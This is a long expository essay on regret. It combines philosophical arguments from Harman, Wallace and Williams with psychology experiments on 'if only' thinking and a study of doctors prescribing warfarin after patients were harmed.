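Regret can also disappear even though the mistake was real. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman discusses a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a baby. She knows that a baby would disrupt her education and that she would be a better mother later. But she also knows that she would love the child and be glad she had him, so she concludes that she should conceive now.

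Harman thinks the girl's prediction is right but her conclusion is wrong. A mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists even if she sees that waiting would have been better overall. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she does not yet have the reason that will make her gladness reasonable. Harman says people may have good reason to trust what they expect to believe later, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth does not change in the meantime. The same reasoning does not apply to the mother's gladness, because it depends on a love she does not have yet.

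If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad she did. She will be glad whichever choice she makes, so she cannot use her gladness to judge which was better. Comparing the strength of her gladness does not help either. Harman describes a mother of four who can only just cope, and who knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad. If she does not, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent, although not having the child is the better decision.

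Someone might object that the teenage mother's choice was at least good for her child, who would not otherwise exist. Harman therefore adds the case of parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the adult whom deafness has helped to shape. This child would have existed either way. But the teenage mother is the safer example, because calling the parents' choice a mistake requires assuming that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Harman admits is controversial.

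Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is the better one. If she stays in to work on her paper and is glad the next day, she is glad because working on it was the better choice. The evidence fails when the gladness comes from an attachment that the choice itself produced. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses a related worry that parents who are asked whether parenthood is worthwhile will think about how glad they are that their own children exist.

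Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, reaches a similar conclusion about a young mother by a stronger argument. He defines all-in regret as a preference that the past had been different, strong enough that the person would change it if they could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and nobody can hold both about the same thing. The mother affirms her child's existence, which depended on her decision to conceive. She is therefore committed to affirming that decision and cannot regret it all-in, even though it was the wrong decision.

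Wallace applies this to another of Williams's examples, a painter loosely based on Gauguin who abandons his family for his art. Williams argued that only success could justify the painter's choice. If he failed as an artist, he would be proved wrong, but if an injury stopped him painting, he would never know whether he had been wrong. Wallace replies that a successful painter may be unable to regret leaving his family even if he was not justified in doing so.

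### The driver twenty years later

The lorry driver's regret is a good test of these views because it may last for the rest of his life and change nothing. On Williams's view, it can still be fitting after twenty years, and the driver need not show that it has improved him. Hurka's proportionality view, extended from lost benefits to harms, would also limit how strong the regret should be, because regret can be excessive even when the harm is real. Spinoza and Bittner would see no merit in it once the driver has done what he can for the family.

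Now suppose the driver joined a support group because of the accident, met his wife there, and has a daughter. She would not exist if the child had not died. According to Wallace, the driver's love for his daughter commits him to affirming everything her existence required, including the child's death. Wallace accepts that attachments may commit people to affirming even historical atrocities, and calls this a modest form of nihilism. Many readers will take the driver's case as a reason to doubt that love commits anyone to so much. Harman claims only that it can be reasonable to prefer a past that includes the death, so the driver need not prefer it.

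She also points out that people can regret an action, in the sense of recognising that something about it was bad, without wishing, all things considered, that they had not done it. The driver can regret the accident in this sense and still be glad of his daughter. He may say that he would not undo that day, or be unable to say whether he would, and still truthfully say that he regrets killing the child.

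## Experiments in which people chose better after regret

The lorry driver's "if only" gives him nothing to practise. Psychologists have mostly tested the functional theory on people who can soon try again, such as students who have just done badly at a word puzzle and can attempt another a few minutes later.

### Anagrams

In *The functional basis of counterfactual thinking*, Roese (1994) reported three experiments that most later work builds on. In the first, people recalled something bad that had happened to them and imagined how it could have gone better or worse. Those who imagined a worse outcome felt better afterwards. In the second, students recalled a disappointing exam, and those who imagined a better result intended more strongly to do things that would help them succeed.

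The third experiment measured performance. People solved anagrams on a computer, imagined how they might have done better or worse, and then solved more. Those who imagined doing better improved more than those who imagined doing worse. People also improved more if they thought of something they could have added, such as trying another combination of letters, than if they thought of something they should have left out. Since Roese assigned each person a kind of thought, the result can't be explained by good puzzle-solvers being more inclined to think "if only".

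However, the different thoughts did not leave people in significantly different moods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the thought helps, but little evidence that the pain of regret does.

Markman, McMullen and Elizaga (2008), in *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance*, looked at mood more closely. They gave 80 psychology students ten sets of letters, each of which could form two to four words. The computer then showed every student a score of half the possible words, which left everyone similar room to imagine doing better or worse.

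Among the students who imagined doing better, some compared their result with the better one, and others pictured the better one as if it had happened. Comparing is closer to regret because it focuses on the gap between the two results. Students who compared were in a worse mood (3.35 against 5.17 on a scale from 1 to 9), spent longer on the next ten anagrams (908 seconds against 640) and found more words (16.4 against 12.1). Both groups averaged about 1.1 words a minute, so those who compared found more words because they worked for longer.

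A bad mood also went with persistence when students imagined doing worse than they had. Those who vividly pictured a worse performance felt worse than those who compared their own result favourably with one, and they found more words (14.6 against 11.6). Picturing a worse performance doesn't provide a plan for improving, so this seems to be the content-neutral pathway, in which a bad feeling raises effort regardless of the thought that caused it.

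The content of the students' thoughts seems to have mattered too. Two judges rated how useful each student's thoughts were. They gave a high score to "I can discover more words by finding commonly used words within the letters" and a low score to imagining the answers appearing easily. Among students who imagined doing better, those with more useful thoughts found more words, even after Markman and colleagues adjusted for mood and time spent. But this result is a correlation within about 40 students, and the mood questions covered feeling happy, tense, discouraged or relaxed but did not cover regret.

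Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *The Role of Relevant Information in Functional Counterfactual Thinking* (Smallman, 2010) describes a 1999 study by Nasco and Marsh of students who had received an exam grade. "If only" thoughts about the grade were associated with improvement on the next exam. This association was mediated by students' belief that the action they had in mind, such as reading the textbook thoroughly, would have raised their grade. But the students were not assigned their thoughts, so keen students may have had more of them and also worked harder.

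Some later attempts have failed. In a doctoral thesis, Bogani designed a new task to answer objections that the theory's defenders had raised against earlier tests. Most of the results still did not fit the theory.

### Two boxes and ten tokens

In *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014) measured regret and then watched the same person face the same choice again, which none of the studies above did. They ran four experiments with 326 children. They chose children because regret seems to appear between the ages of about five and seven, so a single school class can contain some who feel it and some who don't yet.

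Each child chose between two coloured boxes and found one token, which could later be exchanged for stickers. The child showed how this felt by pointing an arrow at one of five cartoon faces. The experimenter then opened the other box, which always contained ten tokens, and asked whether the child now felt happier, sadder or the same. Every child had already played a baseline game with another pair of boxes, each holding one token. The researchers counted a child as feeling regret if the second box made the child sadder in the ten-token game but not in the baseline game.

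The next day the children made both choices again. The experimenter reminded them which boxes they had picked and told them the prizes were in the same places. Before each choice the child received one token, and had to give it up to switch. In the ten-token game, a child who stayed ended up with two tokens and a child who switched ended up with ten. In the baseline game, staying gave two tokens and switching gave one. The researchers counted a child as switching adaptively only if they switched in the ten-token game and stayed in the baseline game. A child who chose at random would do this one time in four.

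In the first experiment, 17 of 26 five-year-olds switched to the ten tokens, but 19 of the 26 also paid to swap one token for another in the baseline game, so their switching is not good evidence of learning. Only one five-year-old switched adaptively, compared with 18 of 28 seven-year-olds and 19 of 24 nine-year-olds. The number who felt regret also rose with age, from 6 five-year-olds to 19 seven-year-olds and 23 nine-year-olds. But many other abilities improve between five and nine, and none of the six five-year-olds who felt regret switched adaptively.

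The next two experiments therefore used only six- and seven-year-olds. In the first, 26 of the 38 children who felt regret switched adaptively (68%), compared with 10 of the 32 who did not feel regret (31%). In the second, a repeat of the first, the figures were 38 of 61 (62%) and 18 of 52 (35%). Age did not explain the difference in either experiment, and a vocabulary test did not explain it in the second. After adjustment, children who felt regret had about five times the odds of switching adaptively in the first experiment and about three times the odds in the second.

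This is still a correlation, because the researchers sorted the children by how they reacted rather than causing only some of them to feel regret. Whatever made a child react may also have made the child switch. For example, a child who carefully compares the two boxes is likely to mind getting the worse one and to work out that it is worth giving up one token to get ten. O'Connor and colleagues cite earlier work in which children who were better at changing rules in a button-pressing task were also more likely to feel regret.

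The baseline game gives another reason to suspect a difference of this kind. Both boxes held one token, so nobody had anything to regret. Yet in the first of the two experiments, 17 of the 32 children without regret paid for the pointless swap, compared with 11 of the 38 with regret. In the repeat, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

Even if regret did cause the switching, the task made it unusually easy for regret to lead to a better choice. The children could not have known on the first day which box was better, so they had not decided badly. After seeing inside the other box, they knew which one to choose the next day, because the experimenter promised that the prizes would stay put. A commuter who hits one traffic jam, by contrast, has no guarantee that the roads will be the same tomorrow.

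### What a reminder did

O'Connor and colleagues wondered whether children without regret had forgotten what was in the boxes. Their last experiment involved 60 more six- and seven-year-olds. On the second day, before each child chose, the experimenter pointed to each box and asked how many tokens it held, but gave no feedback on the answers.

All but one of the children correctly answered the memory question about the ten-token game, and the one who didn't had felt regret. Then 35 of the 36 children who had felt regret switched to the better box, as did 21 of the 24 who had not. In the two earlier experiments, which did not include a memory question, only 54 of 84 children without regret switched.

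| | Switched to the ten tokens: regret | Switched to the ten tokens: no regret | Paid for a pointless swap: regret | Paid for a pointless swap: no regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 37 of 38 | 18 of 32 | 11 of 38 | 17 of 32 |
| No reminder, repeat | 53 of 61 | 36 of 52 | 19 of 61 | 21 of 52 |
| Reminder | 35 of 36 | 21 of 24 | 10 of 36 | 15 of 24 |

The children's explanations changed in the same direction. Among the children without regret who switched to the ten tokens, 14 of 36 in the repeat without a reminder gave a reason such as the other box having the better prize. After the reminder, 15 of 21 gave such a reason.

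O'Connor and colleagues infer that regret works by reminding children of the previous day's result when they face the same choice again. Children who felt regret seem to have recalled the ten tokens unprompted, while the others knew about the tokens but didn't use that knowledge until an adult asked. The children without regret could also imagine the alternative. In a separate game with pencils, 52 of the 60 children correctly said how they would have felt with the other prize, and the other eight were split evenly between the two groups.

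This explanation does not depend on the children fearing more regret, which six- and seven-year-olds seem too young to do. In an earlier study with three boxes, some children hoped that the box they had turned down was empty, but only from the age of nine or ten.

So a simple question produced most of regret's effect on getting the ten tokens, but the two groups still differed. In the baseline game, 15 of the 24 children without regret paid for a pointless swap, although they had just been asked what was in both boxes. At most 9 of them could have switched adaptively, compared with at least 25 of the 36 children with regret. This gap is close to the one in the earlier experiments.

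About half of the children without regret who made the pointless swap said they just wanted a different box. They may have liked novelty enough to give something up for it, or they may not have realized they were giving anything up. Either way, a reminder did not give them what the other children had, and regret about ten tokens does not obviously explain the difference.

The comparison is also between different groups of children, tested in different experiments. A stronger test would be to ask a random half of one group what the boxes held and check whether the question closed the gap.

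### Patients who reported no regret

Some patients with brain injuries seem not to feel regret at all. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) used a gambling task to compare healthy people with patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. Healthy people's feelings depended on what the other gamble would have paid, and they learned from those feelings to choose in ways that kept later regret low. The patients did not report regret or anticipate the bad consequences of their choices.

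This may not show that people need regret in order to learn, although it is often taken that way, because an injury removes more than one thing at a time. If it stops a patient from comparing the two gambles, the patient will neither feel regret nor learn from the comparison, and the missing feeling will not have caused the failure to learn. The task also involved repeated gambles, and O'Connor and colleagues point out that with many trials it is hard to separate the effect of regret already felt from the effect of regret expected next time.

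It is also unclear which part of the brain was responsible, because we don't know how far the damage extended in these patients, and neighbouring areas may do different jobs. Some brain-imaging work suggests that the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex links expected feelings to later choices, while the outer part handles comparisons after a choice.

Bault, di Pellegrino and colleagues later studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex. They also included patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, which helps separate the effects of ventromedial damage from those of brain injury in general. They proposed that people use different brain networks depending on whether the better result came from an option they had rejected or from somebody else's choice. If so, a patient who learns nothing from his own rejected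 gamble might still learn from watching another player win.

Patients with frontal damage also seem to resemble the children in one respect. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain-injured patients, people with prefrontal damage produce fewer "if only" thoughts than others when they recall something bad that happened, but just as many when researchers guide them with specific questions. It would be worth testing whether such questions also improve their gambling. *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, another review, expresses caution about helping these patients because they lack insight into how well they think about alternatives. Patients who don't notice the problem are unlikely to start asking themselves the questions.

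### Is the pain necessary?

Pain may be useful mainly when nothing else will remind someone of the lesson. The children without regret needed an adult to ask the right question at the right moment, whereas the children with regret mostly managed without one. In the anagram study, students in a bad mood worked longer, and a student who felt fine might have needed a teacher or a deadline to keep going. A reminder can replace the pain only if someone knows when the choice will come again and what the person should remember.

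Perhaps people need to feel regret at first but learn more if they then stop punishing themselves. In *Self-Compassion Promotes Personal Improvement From Regret Experiences via Acceptance*, Zhang and Chen (2016) studied self-compassion, or treating one's own failings with the kindness one would show a friend. They began with regrets posted anonymously on a blog. Raters judged that writers who described their regret with more self-compassion had improved more as a result of the regret. In a second study, people who were generally more self-compassionate reported more improvement, and observers agreed.

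The third study was an experiment in which one group wrote about a regret from a self-compassionate perspective. Another was asked to write about a regret while "validating your positive (rather than negative) qualities" (quoted in Dean, 2022, *How To Cope With Regrets Using This Writing Instruction*). A control group did not write about a regret. According to Live Science's *Science Finds a Way to Overcome Life's Regrets*, the self-compassion group reported more acceptance, forgiveness and personal improvement than either of the others. Greater acceptance partly accounted for the greater improvement.

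The useful comparison, between the two groups that wrote about regrets, suggests that being kind to oneself has an effect that thinking about one's good points does not. But neither group dwelt on the regret in the ordinary painful way, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-compassion works better than self-reproach. The control group doesn't help, because people who haven't written about a regret have little reason to report having improved from one.

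All of the improvement in the experiment was also self-reported. Zhang suggested to Live Science that self-compassionate people may be able to face their regrets, see what went wrong and choose better in future. That is plausible, but the experiment did not give anyone a later choice, and people who feel improved after writing kindly about a mistake may still repeat it.

These results do not support trying to prevent regret altogether. Everyone in the self-compassion group had a regret to write about, and acceptance here means accepting what happened, which is different from never noticing that another choice would have been better. To test whether the pain itself helps people choose better, researchers could let people make a poor choice, comfort a random half of them while making sure that everyone remembers the result, and offer the choice again. If the comforted half chose just as well,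 the extra pain felt by the other half would not have improved their choices.

### Large and rare decisions

A man of forty might regret turning down a job abroad. If his choice had worked like the box task, he would have seen exactly how the job would have gone, and the next day he would have been offered it again on the same terms. Instead, he will probably never find out what it was like. If another offer comes in ten years, it will be for a different job, and he may have children at school or a parent who needs him nearby. Saying yes could then be the worse decision, even if it would have been right the first time.

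Krott and Oettingen (2018) point out that most experiments on the benefits of "if only" thinking have used repeatable laboratory tasks, such as anagrams, in which people expected a chance to do better. In a 1993 experiment that Markman and colleagues describe, people who played blackjack against a computer were more likely to imagine a better result if they thought they had three more hands to play than if they thought they had finished. An experiment that promises another try may therefore prompt more useful thoughts than a decision people expect to make only once.

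Rare decisions also call for more general lessons. Smallman found that "if only" thoughts strengthened people's intentions to do specific things, and that a thought about one action could strengthen the intention to take another relevant one. They did not strengthen intentions about broad categories of behaviour or about character. That suits a student who thinks "if only I had read the textbook" and might then also do the practice questions. But the man who turned down the job may need to learn something like "I give too much weight to what my friends will say", which is closer to a trait than an action.

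The small stakes also limit what we can learn from these experiments. A child who gets the wrong box loses nine tokens, and a student who misses half the anagrams loses nothing. Losing a marriage or a home can leave someone too distressed to plan anything, or it can make the regret so hard to ignore that the lesson lasts for decades. We can't learn which is more common by studying a few minutes of mild discouragement in a laboratory.

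Longer experiments could hardly settle this. Researchers can score the second choice in the box task because they know that ten tokens are better than one. To score a man's decision to take the next job abroad, they would need to know how his life would have gone had he stayed, and they would need many such decisions to separate good judgement from luck.

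## Experiments in which regret taught the wrong lesson or none

In blackjack, researchers can tell a good decision from a bad one by calculating the odds. Players who regretted a good decision were more likely to make a bad one in the next hand.

### Stopping at 18

A blackjack player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. In *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015), Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante had 105 students in Trieste play two hands against a computer, each for a prize of 5 euros. The researchers had rigged the game, so in the first hand everyone received a two, a six and a picture card (worth 10), for a total of 18. The students then had to decide whether to draw another card. Ninety of them stopped, and all ninety lost because the dealer finished on 19.

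The computer showed each of these 90 players the card they would have drawn. Half saw a two, which would have brought them to 20 and won the hand. The other half saw an eight, which would have taken them over 21, so they would have lost anyway. The two groups felt about equally bad (3.16 and 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7). But players who saw the two reported more regret (3.21 against 1.31), and players who saw the eight reported more disappointment (5.23 against 3.68). Any difference in what they did next is therefore unlikely to come from how bad they felt overall about losing.

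In the second hand everyone had 18 again, this time from an eight and a picture card. Of the 45 players who had earlier seen the two, 20 (44%) drew another card, compared with 11 of the 45 (24%) who had earlier seen the eight.

Drawing on 18 is a mistake because only an ace, a two or a three keeps the player from going over 21. A full pack has 12 of these cards, and 50 cards remain after the player's eight and picture card are removed, so the chance of a safe card is 24%. A player who draws therefore goes over 21 and loses 76% of the time, whatever the dealer holds. Stopping loses only if the dealer finishes on 19, 20 or 21, which happens a little over 40% of the time under the usual casino rules. The first hand gave players no reason to expect better odds. If the computer was still dealing from the same pack, there was one fewer safe card, because the players had already seen a two.

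However, the difference between the groups is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .05), and it would not have been if one fewer player in the regret group had drawn a card. Regret also can't explain all of the switching, since 11 players with little to regret abandoned a choice they had made correctly a few minutes earlier. Among all 90 players, those who reported more regret were more likely to draw, but this is a correlation, and people who regret a lost hand more may also be more impulsive.

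### From one game to another

Marcatto and colleagues ran a second study to find out why regret leads people to switch. Someone who has just felt regret may avoid whatever he did last time, or he may fear feeling regret again and choose whatever seems least likely to cause it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed a game in which each would lead to different behaviour.

They used a game called Red & Black. The player sees ten cards lying face down, nine of them red queens and one a black queen. Each red queen adds 50 cents to the winnings, but the black queen wipes them out and ends the game. The player can stop at any time. Someone who plans to turn over k cards has a (10 − k)/10 chance of avoiding the black queen, and so wins this much on average:

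average winnings = 0.50 × k × (10 − k)/10 euros

A plan to stop after five cards yields 1.25 euros, compared with 1.20 for six, 1.05 for seven and 0.80 for eight, so stopping after five is best. A player who feared regret would stop early, but one who had just regretted stopping and was avoiding that decision would keep going.

The study involved 80 new students. Most first played the rigged hand of blackjack, and the researchers again left out the few who did not stop at 18. That left 25 players who had seen the winning two, 25 who had seen the losing eight, and 25 who had not played blackjack. Players who had seen the two turned over 7.04 cards on average, compared with 6.24 for those who had seen the eight and 6.04 for those who had not played. The researchers had arranged for the black queen to appear only as the eighth card. Of the 25 players who had seen the two, 14 reached the queen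 and lost everything, compared with 5 of 25 in each of the other groups.

So regret seems to have made players avoid stopping, even in a game with different odds. Marcatto and colleagues call this a "regret heuristic", in which people judge an option by how it turned out last time instead of by how likely it is to succeed. The result also fits the content-specific pathway, in which an "if only" thought supplies a plan. "If only I had taken another card" was true of the first hand, but it supplied a clear but bad plan, which the players seem to have carried out.

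These groups were small too, although the differences were clearer than in the first study (p = .02 and .01). The two games were also similar. Both were card games on a screen in which the player ended the turn by pressing a button labelled "stop". The players may have learned to avoid that button, which would be a much narrower effect than regret over a card game changing how someone invests.

### What people imagine after they fail

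The blackjack players could at least act on their "if only" thought. *Questioning the preparatory function of counterfactual thinking* (Mercier, Rolison and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who have just failed at something mostly think of changes they could not make.

In the first experiment, students in Venice spent three minutes looking for hidden words in a grid of letters. A computer then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. It also told them that they would soon do a similar puzzle. Some of those who were told they had done badly completed the sentence "Things would have been better for me, if…", while others completed "Things will be better for me in the next game, if…". Two judges classified a thought as controllable if it was about something the person could change in the next attempt, such as strategy or concentration, and as uncontrollable if it was about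 the rules, the time limit or a lack of talent.

The next two experiments used American volunteers and a harder puzzle, in which they had 20 or 15 seconds to rank five people by height from four clues. This time the computer told them their real results. The table gives the share of people who failed and whose first thought was controllable.

| | Looking back | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | 35% | 77% |
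| Height puzzle, 20 seconds | 9% | 61% |
| Height puzzle, 15 seconds | 15% | 79% |

In the last experiment, Mercier and colleagues asked two more groups to look back and think of something that would help them, or another player, do better next time. Now 72% and 68% began with something controllable. So people could find a useful "if only" thought when asked, much as the children without regret could say what was in each box. If such thoughts existed mainly to prepare people for another attempt, people should have had them without a prompt.

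Children may be more willing than adults to blame their own mistakes. *The game would have been better for me if*, a study of children aged 8 to 13, found the same difference between looking back and looking ahead. But after a task that made errors obvious, the children named their own errors more often than adults did.

Defenders of the functional theory attributed these results to the tasks. Roese and Epstude argued in 2017 that someone who fails a very simple task could have done few things differently, so when asked for an "if only" thought, they mention the rules or the time limit. A person who fails at a negotiation has many more options. This argument is reasonable for a 15-second puzzle, where "if only I had had longer" may well be the correct explanation. But most of the people who looked ahead easily found something they could change in the same puzzle.

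### A game with more to change

For *Examining the Preparatory Function of Counterfactual Thinking*, Bogani (2023) built a video game to test the theorists' reply. Players fired 12 shots at a moving target, each worth up to 10 points. The wind, the obstacles, and the target's size and speed varied from shot to shot, and the screen showed all of them. Players could therefore improve in several ways, such as waiting longer before firing or paying more attention to the wind.

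In the first experiment, 300 people played an easy, intermediate or difficult version and then completed the sentence "My score would have been higher than [their score], if only…". In the easy version, 51% named something they could control. This fell to 39% in the intermediate version and 17% in the difficult one, where players averaged 12.5 points out of 120. So the players who did worst were the least likely to think of something they could do about it. In a second experiment, Bogani told some players that 72% of the others had beaten them. This made little difference: 39% of them named something controllable, compared with 43% of players who did not receive the message.

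However, these figures depend on a strict definition of control. Across the thesis's three shooting experiments, 14% of the answers were wishes for more or different practice. Bogani counted these as uncontrollable because nobody can practise much in the minute before a second game. But a student with another exam next month can practise, and "if only I had practised more" is the kind of thought that is useful according to the functional theory. Counting these answers as controllable raises the controllable share from 39% to 53%.

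The third experiment tested whether the thoughts helped, and its results are harder to reconcile with the functional theory. People knew from the start that they would play the intermediate version twice. Between the games, about two thirds of them had to complete the "if only" sentence.

| Thought between the games | First score | Second score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something controllable (133 people) | 40.9 | 48.0 | 7.1 |
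| Something uncontrollable (192 people) | 37.2 | 41.4 | 4.2 |
| Not asked (168 people) | 37.9 | 45.1 | 7.2 |

People who thought of something they could control improved no more than people who were not asked to think of anything. People who thought of something outside their control improved less, but the difference could be due to chance. The results were similar when Bogani looked only at players who believed they could do better in the second game, although the functional theory predicts that these players would benefit most.

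Some players acted on their "if only" thoughts. Those who wished they had taken more time spent about 0.3 seconds longer on each shot in the second game, while players who were not asked sped up by about 0.4 seconds. Among those who wished for more time, players who slowed down more also improved more, but the group did not improve significantly more than the other players.

The experiment also tested the effect of the bad feeling itself, which few experiments do. Between games, players rated how unhappy, regretful, ashamed, disappointed and angry they felt about their score. A combined measure of these feelings did not predict how well they played next. This is evidence against the content-neutral pathway, in which feeling bad raises effort, but only for mild feelings about a game.

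However, these ratings create a problem for the main comparison. Asking people how much they regret their score may well make them think "if only", so some of the players who were not asked to write such a thought probably had one anyway. If so, the experiment shows that writing the thought down adds little, which damages the theory less than showing that having the thought adds little.

Bogani, Tentori and colleagues later published these three experiments, with the same conclusions, in *Counterfactual thoughts in complex causal domain* (2024). Other results are mixed. According to Bogani, Maloney and Egan found in 2017 that people got better at anagrams after "if only" thoughts, especially controllable ones. Fernandez and colleagues also found in 2022 that such thoughts helped, but it made no difference whether people thought about things within their control. Epstude, who developed the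 functional theory with Roese, has himself cast doubt on earlier findings about how these thoughts relate to people's focus on making gains or avoiding losses, in a 2022 paper with Winter, *Motivational consequences of counterfactual mindsets*.

Bogani suggests that people mainly use "if only" thoughts to understand why something happened. A player facing a tiny, fast target may correctly decide that nothing he could have done would have mattered much. On this view, people can still learn from these thoughts, but as a by-product of that understanding. Even a thought about something they cannot control, such as the wind, might help them deal with it next time.

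### Excuses

An "if only" thought can also protect people's opinion of themselves. "If only they had given us more time" implies that the person would have succeeded under fair conditions. But this cannot fully explain the thoughts about things people couldn't control. In the first shooting experiment, players blamed the game in only about half of those thoughts. Nearly all the rest were about the players themselves, such as "if only I had better hand-eye coordination", which does little to excuse a failure.

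Thoughts about what a person could have controlled can also serve as excuses. McCrea (2008), in *Self-Handicapping, Excuse Making, and Counterfactual Thinking*, studied students who had failed an exam and admitted making little effort. According to Mercier and colleagues, these students tended to think they could have done better if they had studied more. The thought raised their self-esteem but lowered their motivation to prepare for the next exam.

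"If only I had studied more, I would have passed" is the functional theory's example of a useful thought, but here it had the opposite effect. The thought gives the student a plan, but it also reassures her that she is clever enough to pass. If she takes it mainly as reassurance, she has less reason to study. The thought may be true, so a teacher who checked only whether she had correctly identified the cause of her failure would not notice the problem.

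### False confidence

People can also be wrong about what would have happened. In *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts* (Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues, 2012), 41 psychology students took a practice exam of 16 English, maths, reading and science questions from a guide to an American college entrance test. They went through each question on a computer, with an explanation of the right answer, and reported the first thought that came to mind. They then had at least five minutes to study before a final exam.

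After a wrong answer, some students typed thoughts like "Shoulda read the question more carefully." Their scores on the final exam improved only in the subjects where they had not had such thoughts.

Students also spent less of their optional study time on the subjects with "if only" thoughts (38 seconds, against 117 on the others), but that comparison is misleading. The students averaged 1.41 such thoughts each, so most of the four subjects had none. If they had divided their optional time evenly among the four, the subjects with "if only" thoughts would have received at most about 55 seconds. The students may also have had more of these thoughts about subjects they disliked and did not want to study.

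A second experiment, with 57 students, is more convincing because Petrocelli and colleagues chose at random who would have the thoughts. After each wrong answer, half the students had to write how they might have got it right, and the other half wrote whatever came to mind. The first group spent less time on optional study (136 seconds against 183), and only the second group improved significantly on the final exam. Among students who had done badly on the practice exam, those who imagined getting the answers right also rated their own skills higher.

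Petrocelli and colleagues explain this partly by hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once we know it. A student who has just read why an answer is correct can easily believe that she nearly chose it. If she missed the question because she did not know the grammar, reading it more carefully would not have helped, and she will probably miss the next one like it. In Roese's anagram experiment, by contrast, the obvious thought was to try more combinations of letters, which does help solve anagrams.

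The exam experiments did not measure regret, so they show what "if only" thoughts can do but not how much the pain of those thoughts matters. For example, a student who felt worse about her mistakes might have studied longer.

### When regret improves the next choice

Regret can help only if the person learns something from the result that bears on the next choice. The children learned exactly where the ten tokens were. The blackjack players learned nothing useful, because they could already work out the odds and one lost hand did not change them. Many decisions fall in between. Marcatto and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Ratner and Herbst in which people imagined choosing between two brokers, one with a better record than the other. Some then read that the better broker had failed. They regretted choosing her and were less inclined to choose her again, although her record was still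 better. Suppose she had succeeded 60 times out of 100 and the other broker 50 times out of 100. After one more failure her rate is 60 out of 101, or about 59%, so a client should still prefer her. A larger loss would cause more regret, but it would still be only one failure.

The person also has to find the right cause, and it has to be one they can change. Petrocelli and colleagues add that the person must be motivated to act on it, which McCrea's students were not. The plan may also need to be specific. Bogani cites an earlier study in which people who wished they had taken more time over a word puzzle did not spend longer on the next one. They may not have known what to do with the extra time, whereas some players of the shooting game said they would use it to work out where the target was going.

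Finally, a lesson from regret is useful only if the person faces the same choice again, or one similar enough for the lesson to apply. Marcatto and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zeelenberg and Beattie in which people offered a share of some money to another player, who could accept or refuse it. People who learned that they had offered 10 guilders more than necessary made a lower offer the next time, although they knew they were dealing with a different person. This could be reasonable if most people would accept about the same amount, since one person's minimum would then be some guide to the next person's. But a player who cut his offer by the full 10 guilders would be relying heavily on a single case.

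It also helps to remember the lesson while there is still time to act on it. In a 1999 study by Nasco and Marsh, "if only" thoughts were associated with better exam results, but the researchers had asked students on the day before the next exam to recall those thoughts. Petrocelli and colleagues think this request may have prompted the students to study, which would help explain why their own students, who had no such reminder, did not benefit.

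## What doctors and investors do after a choice turns out badly

Doctors and investors repeatedly make similar choices, with more at stake than the blackjack players had. Hospitals, insurers and brokers keep records of those choices, so researchers can check whether people choose differently after a bad result and whether the change helps. The records used here don't include a measure of regret, so regret is only one possible explanation for what people did.

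### A bleed and a stroke

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. The drug warfarin makes clots less likely but serious bleeding more likely, so a doctor can do harm by prescribing it or by not prescribing it.

Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used Ontario health records to study how doctors responded to different kinds of harm. They found 530 doctors who had a patient on warfarin hospitalized with a serious bleed and who saw other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients before the bleed with the first one after it. Of the earlier patients, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of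 the later ones. Because each comparison was between patients of the same doctor, lasting differences between doctors, such as training or general caution, can't explain the drop.

The researchers did the same for 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. The table gives the change in the odds that a later patient received warfarin, adjusted for the patients' own risks. (A 48% chance means odds of 48 to 52.)

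| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 21% lower | 5% lower |
| 91–180 | 40% lower | 5% higher |
| 181–270 | 39% lower | 22% higher |
| 271–360 | 28% lower | 23% higher |

The first figure for bleeds is borderline statistically significant, and the other three are clearer. Chance could explain all four figures for strokes. At its largest, the drop after a bleed was from 48 patients in 100 receiving warfarin to about 36. The drop may have been smaller at first because some doctors had not yet heard about the bleed. Doctors did not change how often they prescribed ACE inhibitors, another kind of heart drug, so they had not become reluctant to prescribe in general.

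The drop in warfarin prescribing probably did not serve later patients well. About 92% of them were at high risk of stroke under American guidelines, and earlier studies had found that only 30% to 60% of suitable patients took warfarin. But Choudhry and colleagues did not count strokes or bleeds among the later patients, so the harm is inferred.

Some doctors may also have learned something useful that a count of prescriptions would not show. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests, and a doctor who thought "if only I had tested her sooner" might have watched other patients more closely.

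### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Too few patients were taking warfarin to begin with, so if regret corrects mistakes, strokes should have changed doctors' prescribing more than bleeds did. Instead, doctors prescribed warfarin less after a patient taking it bled, though most of their patients probably needed it, and did not clearly prescribe it more after a patient not taking it had a stroke. Either regret caused this and made care worse, or something else caused it and the study is no evidence that regret corrects mistakes.

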